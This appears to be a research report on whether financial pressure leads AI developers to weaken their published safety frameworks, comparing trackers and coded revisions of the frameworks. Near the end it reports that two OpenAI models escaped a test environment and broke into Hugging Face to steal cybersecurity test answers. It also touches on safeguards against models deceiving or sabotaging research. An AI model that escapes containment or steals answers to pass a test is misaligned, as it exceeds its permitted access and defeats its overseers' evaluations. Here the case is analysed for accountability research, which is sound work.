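| Competing firms | Safety data each firm wants, compared with the level best for joint profit | Compared with a market of two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% more | – |
| 5 | 53% more | 17% less |
| 10 | 100% more | 33% less |

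The last column complicates the simple claim that competition is good for safety. Each additional rival leaves a firm with fewer sales, so it has less to gain from making each sale safer. Competing firms invest more in safety than they would as a cartel, but they invest less as their number grows. A larger market tends to raise safety investment, which is the model's best support for the idea that commercial growth helps.

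OpenAI and Anthropic are in the provider's position, though, and the results for the provider are less encouraging. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the provider nothing directly. The provider profits from safety only because customers will pay a higher fee for it, and bargaining leaves part of that gain with the customers. Suppose the provider charges a flat subscription and captures half the gain, and ρ is 0.5. While customers are still adding their own data, the provider ends up with only a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the joint profit of everyone in the market.

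The main version of Tsoy's model has one provider, so it does not describe a race between AI firms. It also assumes that access to the AI model never lets one customer drive the others out of business, that no one runs short of cash, and that extra safety data never makes the AI model less useful. Most importantly for safety frameworks, Tsoy considers toxic language, bad advice and similar errors, but not catastrophic risks.

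That omission shows the limit of the argument from customers. The agency loses bookings when its chatbot misleads a traveller, but it loses little or nothing extra if the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen. Customers will pay to avoid harm to themselves, whereas the frameworks mainly concern harm to everyone else. A provider could make its models more reliable for business while weakening its commitments on biological weapons, and its customers might be content with both.

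### Anthropic's defences against shareholders

Financial strength can protect safety only if the people who supply the money cannot dictate how the firm uses it. Anthropic's share structure gives them little formal power, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven founders jointly control one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. Public shareholders split the other 49.9%, however many shares they buy. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold a class of shares with no vote except where the law requires one.

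The Long-Term Benefit Trust also elects its directors through a single share. Neither the trust's share nor the founders' joint share carries any right to profits, so a founder can give away nearly all of their ordinary shares and keep a say in the controlling vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80%, which should make their personal wealth less sensitive to the share price, although they may still care how much their gifts are worth.

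Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Investors would also find it hard to sue because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose board may weigh a public mission against profit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report on the listing, that status protects directors who put safety ahead of the share price.

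These defences have gaps. Roberto Tallarita's scenario, in which founders and employees side against the trustees, depends on the power to dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz likewise reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. A less drastic option is to contest one particular seat among the four directors the trust chooses. 凤凰网 reports that when the trust names that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of the employees. Without that seat, the trust's choices would not make up a majority of the board. The employees voting would own shares whose value rises or falls with the company's decisions.

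The founders' control can also lapse. Lichtenberg notes that if most of them can't agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares. A dispute among the founders about a risky release could therefore give the deciding vote to the investors the structure was built to keep out. The founders' share disappears once their holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days, which leaves the trust as the main defence.

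How well the trust would perform is uncertain. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the outside lawyers who drafted the trust described a body of experts in AI and ethics. The trust's four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

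OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman shows the limits of formal authority. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors reversed the board's decision. Most of the directors who had voted him out soon left. Fortune (2026) reports an argument that such guardians can harm the cause they guard, because the people at OpenAI who cared most about safety ended up gone. Voting rules can stop an investor from outvoting the founders, but not from selling, and they can't keep an engineer from taking a job elsewhere. Anthropic's structure therefore protects it well against a shareholder revolt but poorly against a shortage of money or staff.

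### Adaptation or retreat

A more sceptical view is that outsiders often can't tell whether a weaker text means the firm has become less careful. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve firms' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Some commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues warn that unless firms publish change logs with reasons, observers cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening.

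Part of the difficulty is that the frameworks seldom state how much risk a firm will accept. If a framework limited the probability of mass casualties that a model could add, a firm could replace one safeguard with a better one, and outsiders could check that it still met the limit and had not retreated. Every firm scored below 25% on defining such a limit. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

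If a firm's commitments are vague, it can also become much less careful without editing them. According to Stelling and colleagues, most of the firms use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including a pause in development. Firms with the strictest documents have the most to delete, so a tracker will tend to find more weakening at firms that promised more.

Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026 but delayed training in November anyway. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any leading firm would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. If he was right, the old promise would not have produced a long pause, and removing it changed the policy's text more than the company's behaviour. The delay does not prove this, because a month or two is much shorter than the pause the old policy might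 have required.

A change log can help show why a policy was revised, but the reasons in it are the firm's own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a log that goes back to the 2023 original. A firm that loosened a rule to save money would have an incentive to attribute the change to something it had learned. To check the stated reason, an outsider would need evidence from before the revision, such as dated test results or internal drafts.

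### Where the predictions differ

Amodei, who thinks money helps, and critics who blame financial pressure should both expect a firm to weaken more commitments when it is short of cash. A study that found this would support both positions and count against the view that revisions merely correct bad rules. They disagree about what happens once the firm has money.

| What to look for | If pressure weakens commitments | If revisions correct bad rules | If financial strength protects safety |
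|---|---|---|---|
| What comes before a weakening | A rival's launch or a cash shortage | Ambiguous tests, failed attempts to comply or a long period of drafting | A cash shortage or a fall in sales |
| After a firm lists its shares | More weakening if the price falls or shareholders push for releases | No change in either direction | Less weakening, and longer delays for safety |
| Which commitments weaken | Those that delay sales | Those that are unreachable or pointless for one firm, while others grow stronger | Those that protect the public more than customers |
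| Wealthy parent companies and start-ups | Both weaken after rivals' launches, but mainly start-ups when cash is low | Similar rates once their models reach similar thresholds | Start-ups weaken more |

The row on commitments is hard to use because a years-long pause is both the most expensive thing Anthropic had promised and, by Karnofsky's account, the least useful for one firm to do alone. Cheaper promises would give a cleaner comparison. If firms under pressure also dropped promises that cost money but worked well for a single firm, such as long tests before release, that would be hard to explain with the theory of bad rules.

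If outsiders cannot tell adaptation from retreat, a real effect will look smaller than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms become less careful in 5% of calm quarters and 10% of quarters under financial pressure, and that in another 15% of each they loosen their wording without changing their practice. A tracker that counts both kinds of change would record a rise from 20% to 25%, an increase of only a quarter, even though pressure had doubled the rate of real retreats.

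A tracker could also overstate the effect of financial pressure. California can fine a firm for breaking its own framework, and a firm about to list its shares has lawyers reading everything it has promised. They may delete a commitment that the firm still intends to honour, only to avoid being sued over it. The tracker would then record a cluster of weakened commitments before listings, even if the firms were no less careful than before.

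## Whether a weakened commitment can be identified and counted

To test whether financial pressure weakens safety commitments, a researcher needs a list of weakened commitments with a date for each. Most existing commitment trackers were built to compare firms with one another, and few keep the dated before-and-after texts that such a list requires.

### Logs, lists and grades

Watchtower, the Midas Project's online dashboard, comes closest to a running log of changes. Zhu notes that it includes edits the firms never announced, and it also records apparent breaches. Gallagher describes Watchtower's findings on four firms, and only Anthropic's case involves a change to the text. The other three involve rules that a firm allegedly evaded or ignored. A researcher would have to sort the entries before counting them, and Zhu points out that Watchtower defines no measure for sorting them.

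The Midas Project (2025) also assessed how well the sixteen firms that signed the Seoul commitments had kept them, and concluded that they had fallen short. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker covers one shared promise, so it does not show how each firm's own written commitments changed over time.

METR's list of published frameworks gives the dates of each firm's first version and latest update. By December 2025 Anthropic had published four versions of its policy, so the list had no dates for the middle two. METR doesn't grade the documents or describe what changed.

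The remaining trackers give scores. Zach Stein-Perlman scored seven firms on his website, AI Lab Watch, which he stopped maintaining in September 2025. The site also listed firms' commitments, but the list had no connection to the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest tracker. For its summer edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine firms on 37 indicators, which range from watermarking to military use. Only four concern safety frameworks.

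Stelling and colleagues examined only frameworks, and their 780 scores reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored firms on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the firms themselves had disclosed. OpenAI met 83% of the indicators, Apple met 13%, and the average firm met 53%. These percentages compare conduct with a fixed text, so they can't show whether a firm has rewritten its own promises.

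| Tracker | What it records | How often | Dated changes to the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | Policy changes and apparent breaches | Continuing | Yes, among other entries |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Sixteen firms' follow-through on the Seoul commitments | Report in February 2025 | No |
| AI Lab Watch | One person's safety scores for seven firms | Unmaintained since September 2025 | No |
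| METR's list | Published frameworks | Occasional updates | First and latest dates only |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Seven reviewers' grades for nine firms on 37 indicators | About twice a year | No |
| Stelling and colleagues | Scores for twelve frameworks on 65 criteria | Once, in 2025 | For two firms |
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Scores for 16 firms on 30 indicators | Once, on evidence to December 2024 | No |
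| Zhu | Each commitment's fate from one version to the next | Once, in September 2026 | Yes, for twelve revisions |

### Why grades make a poor record of change

Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause in February 2026, but the Future of Life Institute gave it the same overall grade, C+, in December 2025 and July 2026. Over the same period OpenAI fell from C+ to C, although it was still using the Preparedness Framework it had published in April 2025. A study that used these grades as its outcome would find a decline at OpenAI but none at Anthropic, even though only Anthropic had rewritten its framework. The index is meant to average opinions across six areas of safety, so a firm can make up for a weaker framework with better testing or more openness.

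The index's written findings report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or voided pledges to pause, but they don't present these changes as a dated series. Suppose a rival launches a model on 1 March and a firm's grade falls between a December edition and a June one. The firm might have loosened its rules in January, before the launch, or in May, after it. The grade would be the same in both cases, but an event study depends on knowing which came first.

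A firm's grade can also fall because the rubric changed. The summer 2026 edition kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both are in the current harms area, which now has nine indicators. If a firm scored 3.0 (a B) on each of the seven old ones and 1.0 (a D) on each of the new ones, its average for the area would fall from 3.0 to about 2.6, roughly a B minus, with equal weights and no change in its behavior. But the reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't work out what the firm would have scored under the old rubric.

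The evidence behind the grades has changed too. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading firms took part in the institute's survey for the first time that winter. A firm that starts answering questions may gain or lose marks for practices it has had for years. AI Lab Watch's scores from before and after May 2025 cannot be compared, because Stein-Perlman introduced a new scorecard that month.

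Some critics object to the graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalizes firms that release their model weights. A constant bias of this kind would distort the ranking of firms, but it would largely cancel out when a researcher compares a firm's current and past scores, whereas the effect of changes in the rubric would not.

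### Dates without meaning

Software can supply the dates that graders lack. Open Terms Archive, which monitors online services' terms, has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025, so it can date an edit to within half a day. But the collection starts more than two years after Anthropic published its first framework, and the date of an edit doesn't show whether the edit mattered.

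ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework* shows that updates to a web page can far outnumber revisions to the document on it. ConductAtlas, an automated monitor, tracked the page for a document OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws. Between July and September 2026 it logged 22 updates. It classified fifteen as minor changes to formatting or links, such as a "Loading" message that came and went or a new item in a list of suggested articles. It found no material change in two more and gave no description of the other five. The monitored text was eight sentences long and stayed at version 1 throughout. Counting each update as a revision would have given one revision every four days.

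Relying on the firms' version numbers leads to the opposite error. Zhu found nine files that firms had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, like the corrected spelling of a contributor's surname. But by 28 March 2025 Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with another file labelled version 1.1 that contained two material changes. One narrowed the scope of the whole document by deleting the words covering models that only match the most capable existing ones. Someone has to read both texts to catch a change like that.

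### How Zhu compares two versions

*Silent Revision* is the only one of these projects that compares successive texts commitment by commitment across the industry. Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve firms, including the nine that replaced earlier files without changing the version label, and stored a digital fingerprint of each so that others can check they have the same text. Seven of the firms had published at least two labelled versions. Those seven had made 19 revisions in total, and Zhu traced twelve of them in full.

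For each commitment in the earlier version, the coder looks for the passage in the later version that serves the same purpose. The firm may have kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. The coder records a commitment that appears only in the later version as an addition. The twelve revisions produced 710 entries, 173 of them additions.

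Some of the rules borrow from the way lawyers read documents. They rank words of obligation from strongest to weakest: "must" and "will", then "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". Replacing a word with one from a lower rank is a weakening. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change because the items define the scope of the commitment, while items introduced by "for example" are only illustrations that the firm can swap freely.

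Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its framework illustrates how the rules apply. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold for speeding up AI research if people had used it, or could use it, to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 counted only actual use and changed the standard to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

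Google DeepMind also renamed the threshold, which doesn't count as a change. Zhu treats the loss of the numbers as a change to the threshold and codes it as a weakening. An outsider could once have compared the pace of research with that of particular years, but "historical rates" could refer to almost any period. The "2x" was only an example, so a lenient reader might dismiss its removal. The other edit, which Zhu's note doesn't mention, seems at least as important, because a model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody has yet used to do so, met the old wording and doesn't meet the new one.

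Other firms also took numbers out of their thresholds. In June 2026 xAI dropped a rule that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, and replaced it with a general judgement that risks are acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer required a full assessment whenever a model had used four times as much effective computing power (a measure that also counts gains in efficiency) as the last one assessed, and required reports every three to six months instead. Such changes make later breaches harder to prove, whatever the firm's reason for them.

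### What the count found

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the firm weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Most of these changes loosened the wording rather than deleting the commitment. Firms gave some explanation for eight revisions, in which they weakened 148 commitments, removed 31 and relocated 8.

The 75% figure covers only the commitments that firms materially changed. The earlier versions contained 536 commitments, counting each once for every revision it went through. Firms weakened, removed or relocated about 43% of those, strengthened 14% and left 43% materially unchanged.

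| Revision | Date | Earlier commitments | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Oct 2024 | 73 | 47 (64%) | 10 | 22 |
| xAI, first to second draft | Feb 2025 | 42 | 1 (2%) | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Apr 2025 | 41 | 30 (73%) | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, second draft to first full version | Aug 2025 | 42 | 17 (40%) | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Sep 2025 | 33 | 17 (52%) | 7 | 8 |
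| xAI, August to December version | Dec 2025 | 43 | 1 (2%) | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | Feb 2026 | 40 | 9 (23%) | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Feb 2026 | 69 | 56 (81%) | 4 | 26 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Apr 2026 | 49 | 11 (22%) | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Apr 2026 | 39 | 6 (15%) | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, December to June version | Jun 2026 | 48 | 24 (50%) | 10 | 10 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Jul 2026 | 17 | 11 (65%) | 4 | 9 |

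The percentages show weakened commitments as a share of the earlier ones. (Zhu's tables disagree by one change for Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, so the rows add up to 307 changes instead of 306.)

Weakening was common but very uneven across firms. Anthropic's two revisions and OpenAI's one account for 133 of the 230 cases. Excluding Anthropic lowers the share of changes that weakened a commitment from 75% to 67%, while excluding any other single firm moves it by at most three percentage points. Anthropic's version 3.0 stands out in both the number and the proportion of changes that weakened a commitment, which fits GovAI's description of it as the policy's most significant update yet.

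The percentages also correct for document length. Meta and Naver each weakened eleven commitments, but Meta had 49 to start with and Naver had 17. Raw counts would partly measure how much each firm had written down.

Zhu's margin of error for the 75% weakening share, 70% to 80%, assumes that the 306 changes are independent. They are not fully independent, because a firm that decides to loosen its framework may change dozens of commitments on the same day. Treating each of the twelve revisions as one observation gives an average weakening share of 69%, with a margin of roughly 54% to 84%. Weakening still looks more common than strengthening, but a study of its causes would have only twelve cases.

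### Changes that firms don't mention

Researchers could skip this reading if the firms' own change logs and announcements were complete. Zhu's main purpose was to measure how much those accounts leave out. Zhu codes a material change as announced if someone reading only the firm's account would learn which commitment changed and in which direction. The change is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its general type without saying what happened to it, and silent if the account doesn't mention the change at all. For example, Google DeepMind's September 2025 announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, so Zhu codes the change to its research threshold as partially announced.

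The strict measure treats partially announced changes as silent and the lenient one doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes.

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so the rates cover the other eight. Of their 392 material changes, including additions, 252 were silent on the strict measure (64%) and 118 on the lenient one (30%).

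Firms described their weakenings less fully than their strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). If every change were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022). The changes aren't independent, so comparing whole revisions is safer. In seven of the eight revisions, a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings was silent. If either direction were equally likely in each revision, at least seven would go the same way about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a general pattern is suggestive but not strong.

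The gap nearly disappears on the lenient measure, which 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings meet. Firms therefore mentioned the areas they were loosening about as often as those they were tightening, but they were less likely to tell readers which way the rules had moved when they loosened them. Zhu doesn't infer that firms meant to hide anything. The people who write change logs may be proudest of what they have added.

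A study that takes its outcome from change logs would find only 57 of the 230 weakened commitments. It could also get the pattern over time wrong. Anthropic clearly announced 26 of the 47 weakenings in its 2024 revision and 13 of the 56 in its February 2026 revision. A count of only the announced weakenings would suggest that the firm retreated half as much in 2026 as in 2024, although the texts show that it retreated further.

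The Californian act has not yet made the logs more reliable. Strict silence was 60% in the three revisions published before the act took effect and 67% in the five published afterwards. A redline, a copy that marks every edit, would do more to reveal changes. Zhu checked one of Anthropic's redlines and found that it marked all five material changes, while the firm's written summaries omitted or obscured two of them. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0.

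### Language models as coders

A Claude model first coded the 710 entries, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu checked 244 of them one by one and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. The same model then coded everything again three times from scratch, and Zhu went back to the texts for the 249 entries where any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model then recoded those 249 entries without seeing Zhu's decisions.

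The coding of the direction of change was consistent. Researchers often measure agreement between coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the outcome of each commitment, the three runs had an alpha of about 0.90. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries and agreed with Zhu's final codes at 0.92. All the corrections together lowered the overall weakening share only from 77% to 75%.

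The codes for silence are much less reliable. The two other models reached an agreement score of only about 0.6 on whether a firm had announced a change fully, partially or not at all, which is below the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. The re-examination and the review that followed it cut the lenient silence rate from 53% to 30%. A study of weakening can rely more on the direction columns than on the disclosure columns.

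Agreement among Claude models does not prove that they are right, since they could share the same misreadings. Only Zhu has checked the codes by hand, and Zhu wrote the rules and had a hypothesis about the result. In the fifty-entry sample, the other two models' codes gave weakening shares of 77% and 78%, compared with 85% from Zhu's. If a change of coder lowered the share by as much across the whole data set, the headline figure would fall to about 67%.

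Using Claude as the coder also raises a concern about bias, because Anthropic makes Claude and its promises were judged along with those of its rivals. The results show no obvious favouritism, since 88% of the material changes to Anthropic's existing commitments count as weakenings, a higher share than at any firm except OpenAI. Human coders could settle the matter using the sample and instructions that Zhu has released.

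How much coding errors distort a study of financial pressure depends on which changes are miscoded. Suppose 80% of changes made under pressure are weakenings, compared with 60% in calm periods, and coders get the direction wrong at random in a tenth of cases. They would record 74% and 58%, so the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 16. More generally, a random error rate of e multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e.

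Coding errors are worse when they depend on what coders know about a firm's troubles, because they can then produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose weakenings make up 60% of changes in both periods, but coders who know that a firm was in trouble misread a tenth of its strengthenings as weakenings. They would then record 64% under pressure and 60% in calm periods. The remedy is to hide the firm's name and the date from the coders. That is difficult because the documents are so well known, and a language model used as a coder may well have seen them in training.

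### How the rules of counting change the answer

Even perfect coders would have to follow rules that somebody chose. The same data give very different shares under different rules.

| Rule | Weakenings | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's main figure | 230 | 306 | 75% |
| Leave out relocated commitments | 222 | 298 | 75% (rounded) |
| Leave out mixed changes | 177 | 252 | 70% |
| Count mixed changes as strengthening | 177 | 306 | 58% |
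| Count additions as strengthening | 230 | 479 | 48% |
| Count both mixed changes and additions as strengthening | 177 | 479 | 37% |

Commitments that were moved to another document make little difference to the total, though individual cases are debatable. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu counts this as a weakening because the commitments left the main policy and survived only in vaguer form. But Anthropic wrote the framework to comply with California's act, so the vaguer promise may be easier for a court to enforce.

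Zhu counts all 54 mixed changes, which weaken a commitment in some ways and strengthen it in others, as weakenings. For example, Meta's old framework gave "Do not release" as the response to a high-risk model. The new one says "Deploy with mitigations", which seems weaker, but it also requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack and reduce the risk to a moderate level, a stricter test than the old text spelled out. A critic would call this a weakening and Meta might call it a clarification, so a careful study should report its results with and without mixed changes.

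The count depends most on how added commitments are treated. Zhu leaves them out of the main figure because there is no earlier commitment to compare them with. That is a reasonable way to study what becomes of existing promises, but it misrepresents a firm that replaces one promise with another, because the removal counts against the firm and the replacement doesn't count. Meta weakened 11 commitments, strengthened 13 and added 57. Under Zhu's rule, nine of the twelve revisions weakened more commitments than they strengthened, but only six did if additions count as strengthening.

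Counting every addition as an improvement would also be wrong. Zhu's definition of a commitment includes statements that a firm "may" do something, so a vague new sentence counts as much as a definite new duty. Some commitments that look new in version 2.0 of Naver's framework may have been in the full 2024 original, of which only an English summary is public.

Finally, a simple count gives every change the same weight. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, which counts as one weakening. Meta's change to its rule on release also counts as one. Meta's revision therefore comes out slightly worse than Microsoft's, with 11 weakenings to 9. If a researcher gave Meta's release change the weight of ten ordinary ones, Meta's total would rise to 20, more than twice Microsoft's. No agreed scale of weights exists, and a researcher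 who picks one after seeing the results can produce almost any ranking.

OpenAI's 2025 revision shows that a count can differ greatly from an expert's overall opinion. In Zhu's data, it has the worst balance of any large revision, with 30 weakenings and 2 strengthenings. Stein-Perlman, a critic of the firm, judged the rewritten framework "clearly better" than the old one, though still totally inadequate. Both assessments can be right, because a document can become clearer and better organized while many of its individual promises become weaker.

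### Using the data to study financial pressure

Comparing start-ups with firms that have other income shows how these choices could affect a real study. If financial pressure weakens commitments, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI should loosen their frameworks more than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. Zhu doesn't make this comparison, but the published counts allow it.

| Measure | Start-ups (7 revisions) | Firms with other income (5 revisions) |
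|---|---|---|
| Weakenings as a share of material changes, without additions | 82% | 59% |
| The same, with additions | 60% | 29% |
| Share of earlier commitments weakened | 49% | 30% |
| Revisions with more weakenings than strengthenings | 6 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Revisions with more weakenings than strengthenings and additions together | 5 of 7 | 1 of 5 |

The start-ups weakened their commitments more on every measure, but the size of the gap depends on the measure used. Their rate is about 1.4 times the other group's on the first measure and twice as high on the second. This is not yet evidence of financial pressure, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have had stricter rules to loosen, and the two groups contain only seven firms. xAI's June 2026 revision is also hard to classify, because xAI already belonged to SpaceX when it rewrote its framework. Moving that revision to the other group narrows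 the gap on the first measure from 23 points to about 22.

A larger gap in the data is that Zhu traced only 12 of the 19 revisions, and six of the seven untraced ones are Anthropic's. Five of these came with redlines, which show every edit, so there was little reason to trace them in a study of silent changes. A study of weakening would have to include them. Zhu checked one, from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, and found four weakened commitments and one addition. The other five may have weakened or strengthened the policy overall. According to Anthropic's own history of the policy, one of them, from March 2025, added detail on required safeguards and a new duty to re-evaluate thresholds.

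Adding the missing revisions would barely change the total number of weakened commitments if the others are as small as the one Zhu checked. But it could substantially change the results of a study that records the quarters in which a firm weakened any commitment. In the main data, Anthropic weakened commitments in two quarters, the last of 2024 and the first of 2026. The April revision adds a third, and the number would rise to six if each of the other missing revisions weakened even one commitment. Zhu has published the texts and the coding rules, so a researcher could code the missing revisions before looking at any financial data.

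## Whether published commitments show what firms actually do

Even a complete record of revisions would cover only what firms wrote. Critics of financial pressure care more about whether firms run the tests, build the safeguards and hold models back as promised. The written record can't settle this, because a firm can break a commitment it still publishes or keep following one it has deleted.

Here, a firm's conduct "holds" if the firm keeps doing what the earlier text required. Text and conduct can combine in four ways. The examples are based on the critics' reading of xAI's behaviour, which xAI rejects.

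| Text | Conduct | Possible example | What a study of text alone would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | OpenAI delays parts of Astra's development while it builds safeguards, August 2026 | No weakening |
| Weakens | Holds | Anthropic delays training in November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause | A weakening, though the firm may be as careful as before |
| Holds | Slips | xAI releases a model that exceeds its limit on dishonesty, August 2025 | No weakening |
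| Weakens | Slips | xAI removes that limit, June 2026 | A weakening, ten months after the conduct changed |

These errors would be worst if financial pressure affected whether a firm rewrote a rule or broke it. A firm seeking investors might prefer to break the rule quietly, because rewriting it could attract bad publicity. The numbers below are invented.

| | 100 calm quarters | 100 pressured quarters |
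|---|---|---|
| Only the text weakens | 6 | 3 |
| Only the conduct slips | 4 | 12 |
| Both | 2 | 3 |
| Weakenings in the text | 8 | 6 |
| Slips in conduct | 6 | 15 |

A study of the commitments' text would find slightly fewer weakenings under financial pressure, even though breaches had more than doubled. California's law, by contrast, encourages firms to rewrite their commitments instead of breaking them, because it penalizes breaches but not open revisions. Some firms may therefore have revised commitments they would otherwise have broken.

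### Three disputed releases

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model has High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI must guard against misuse by customers and, when staff use the model heavily inside the company, against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the release, acknowledged that the firm monitored internal use only after the fact. That monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's standard for internal safeguards.

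The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the firm admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes.

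Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a release.

OpenAI promised to clarify its intended meaning in a future version of the framework. If the critics are right, the firm narrowed a commitment in February through a note in a safety report. A tracker that compares versions of the framework would not show the change until the next version appeared.

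The dispute resumed in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI start-up, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said OpenAI's models now clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The break-in does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, but OpenAI could hardly use its February defence for the newer models.

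Google's case depends on a fact that outsiders can't check. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

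The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

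That inference is plausible, but the scores alone can't establish it, because extra reasoning time can raise a model's score without any change to the model itself. If Google did run the additional evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate and failed only to publish the results.

xAI's rule was the clearest of the three. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

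xAI was still raising private funding when it released Grok Code Fast 1, but SpaceX owned the company by the time it deleted the limit in June 2026. A study based only on published commitments would therefore link the weakening to SpaceX's finances rather than xAI's at the time of the release.

The accounts of Google and xAI come from the Midas Project, which made the accusations, so a researcher should check them against the firms' own documents before coding them as slips. OpenAI and xAI both defended themselves by saying that a rule covered fewer models than critics thought. If they had written those exceptions into their frameworks, Zhu's method would probably have counted each as a material change in scope.

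All three disputes arose at a product release, and Nolan describes GPT-5.3-Codex as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding. Both facts fit the argument about competition, but most of these rules apply only when a firm is about to release something, so disputes would cluster around releases even if competition had no effect.

### OpenAI's pauses

Later in 2026, OpenAI acted to its own disadvantage in ways that the text of its framework does not show. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access. On 7 August, the firm announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold.

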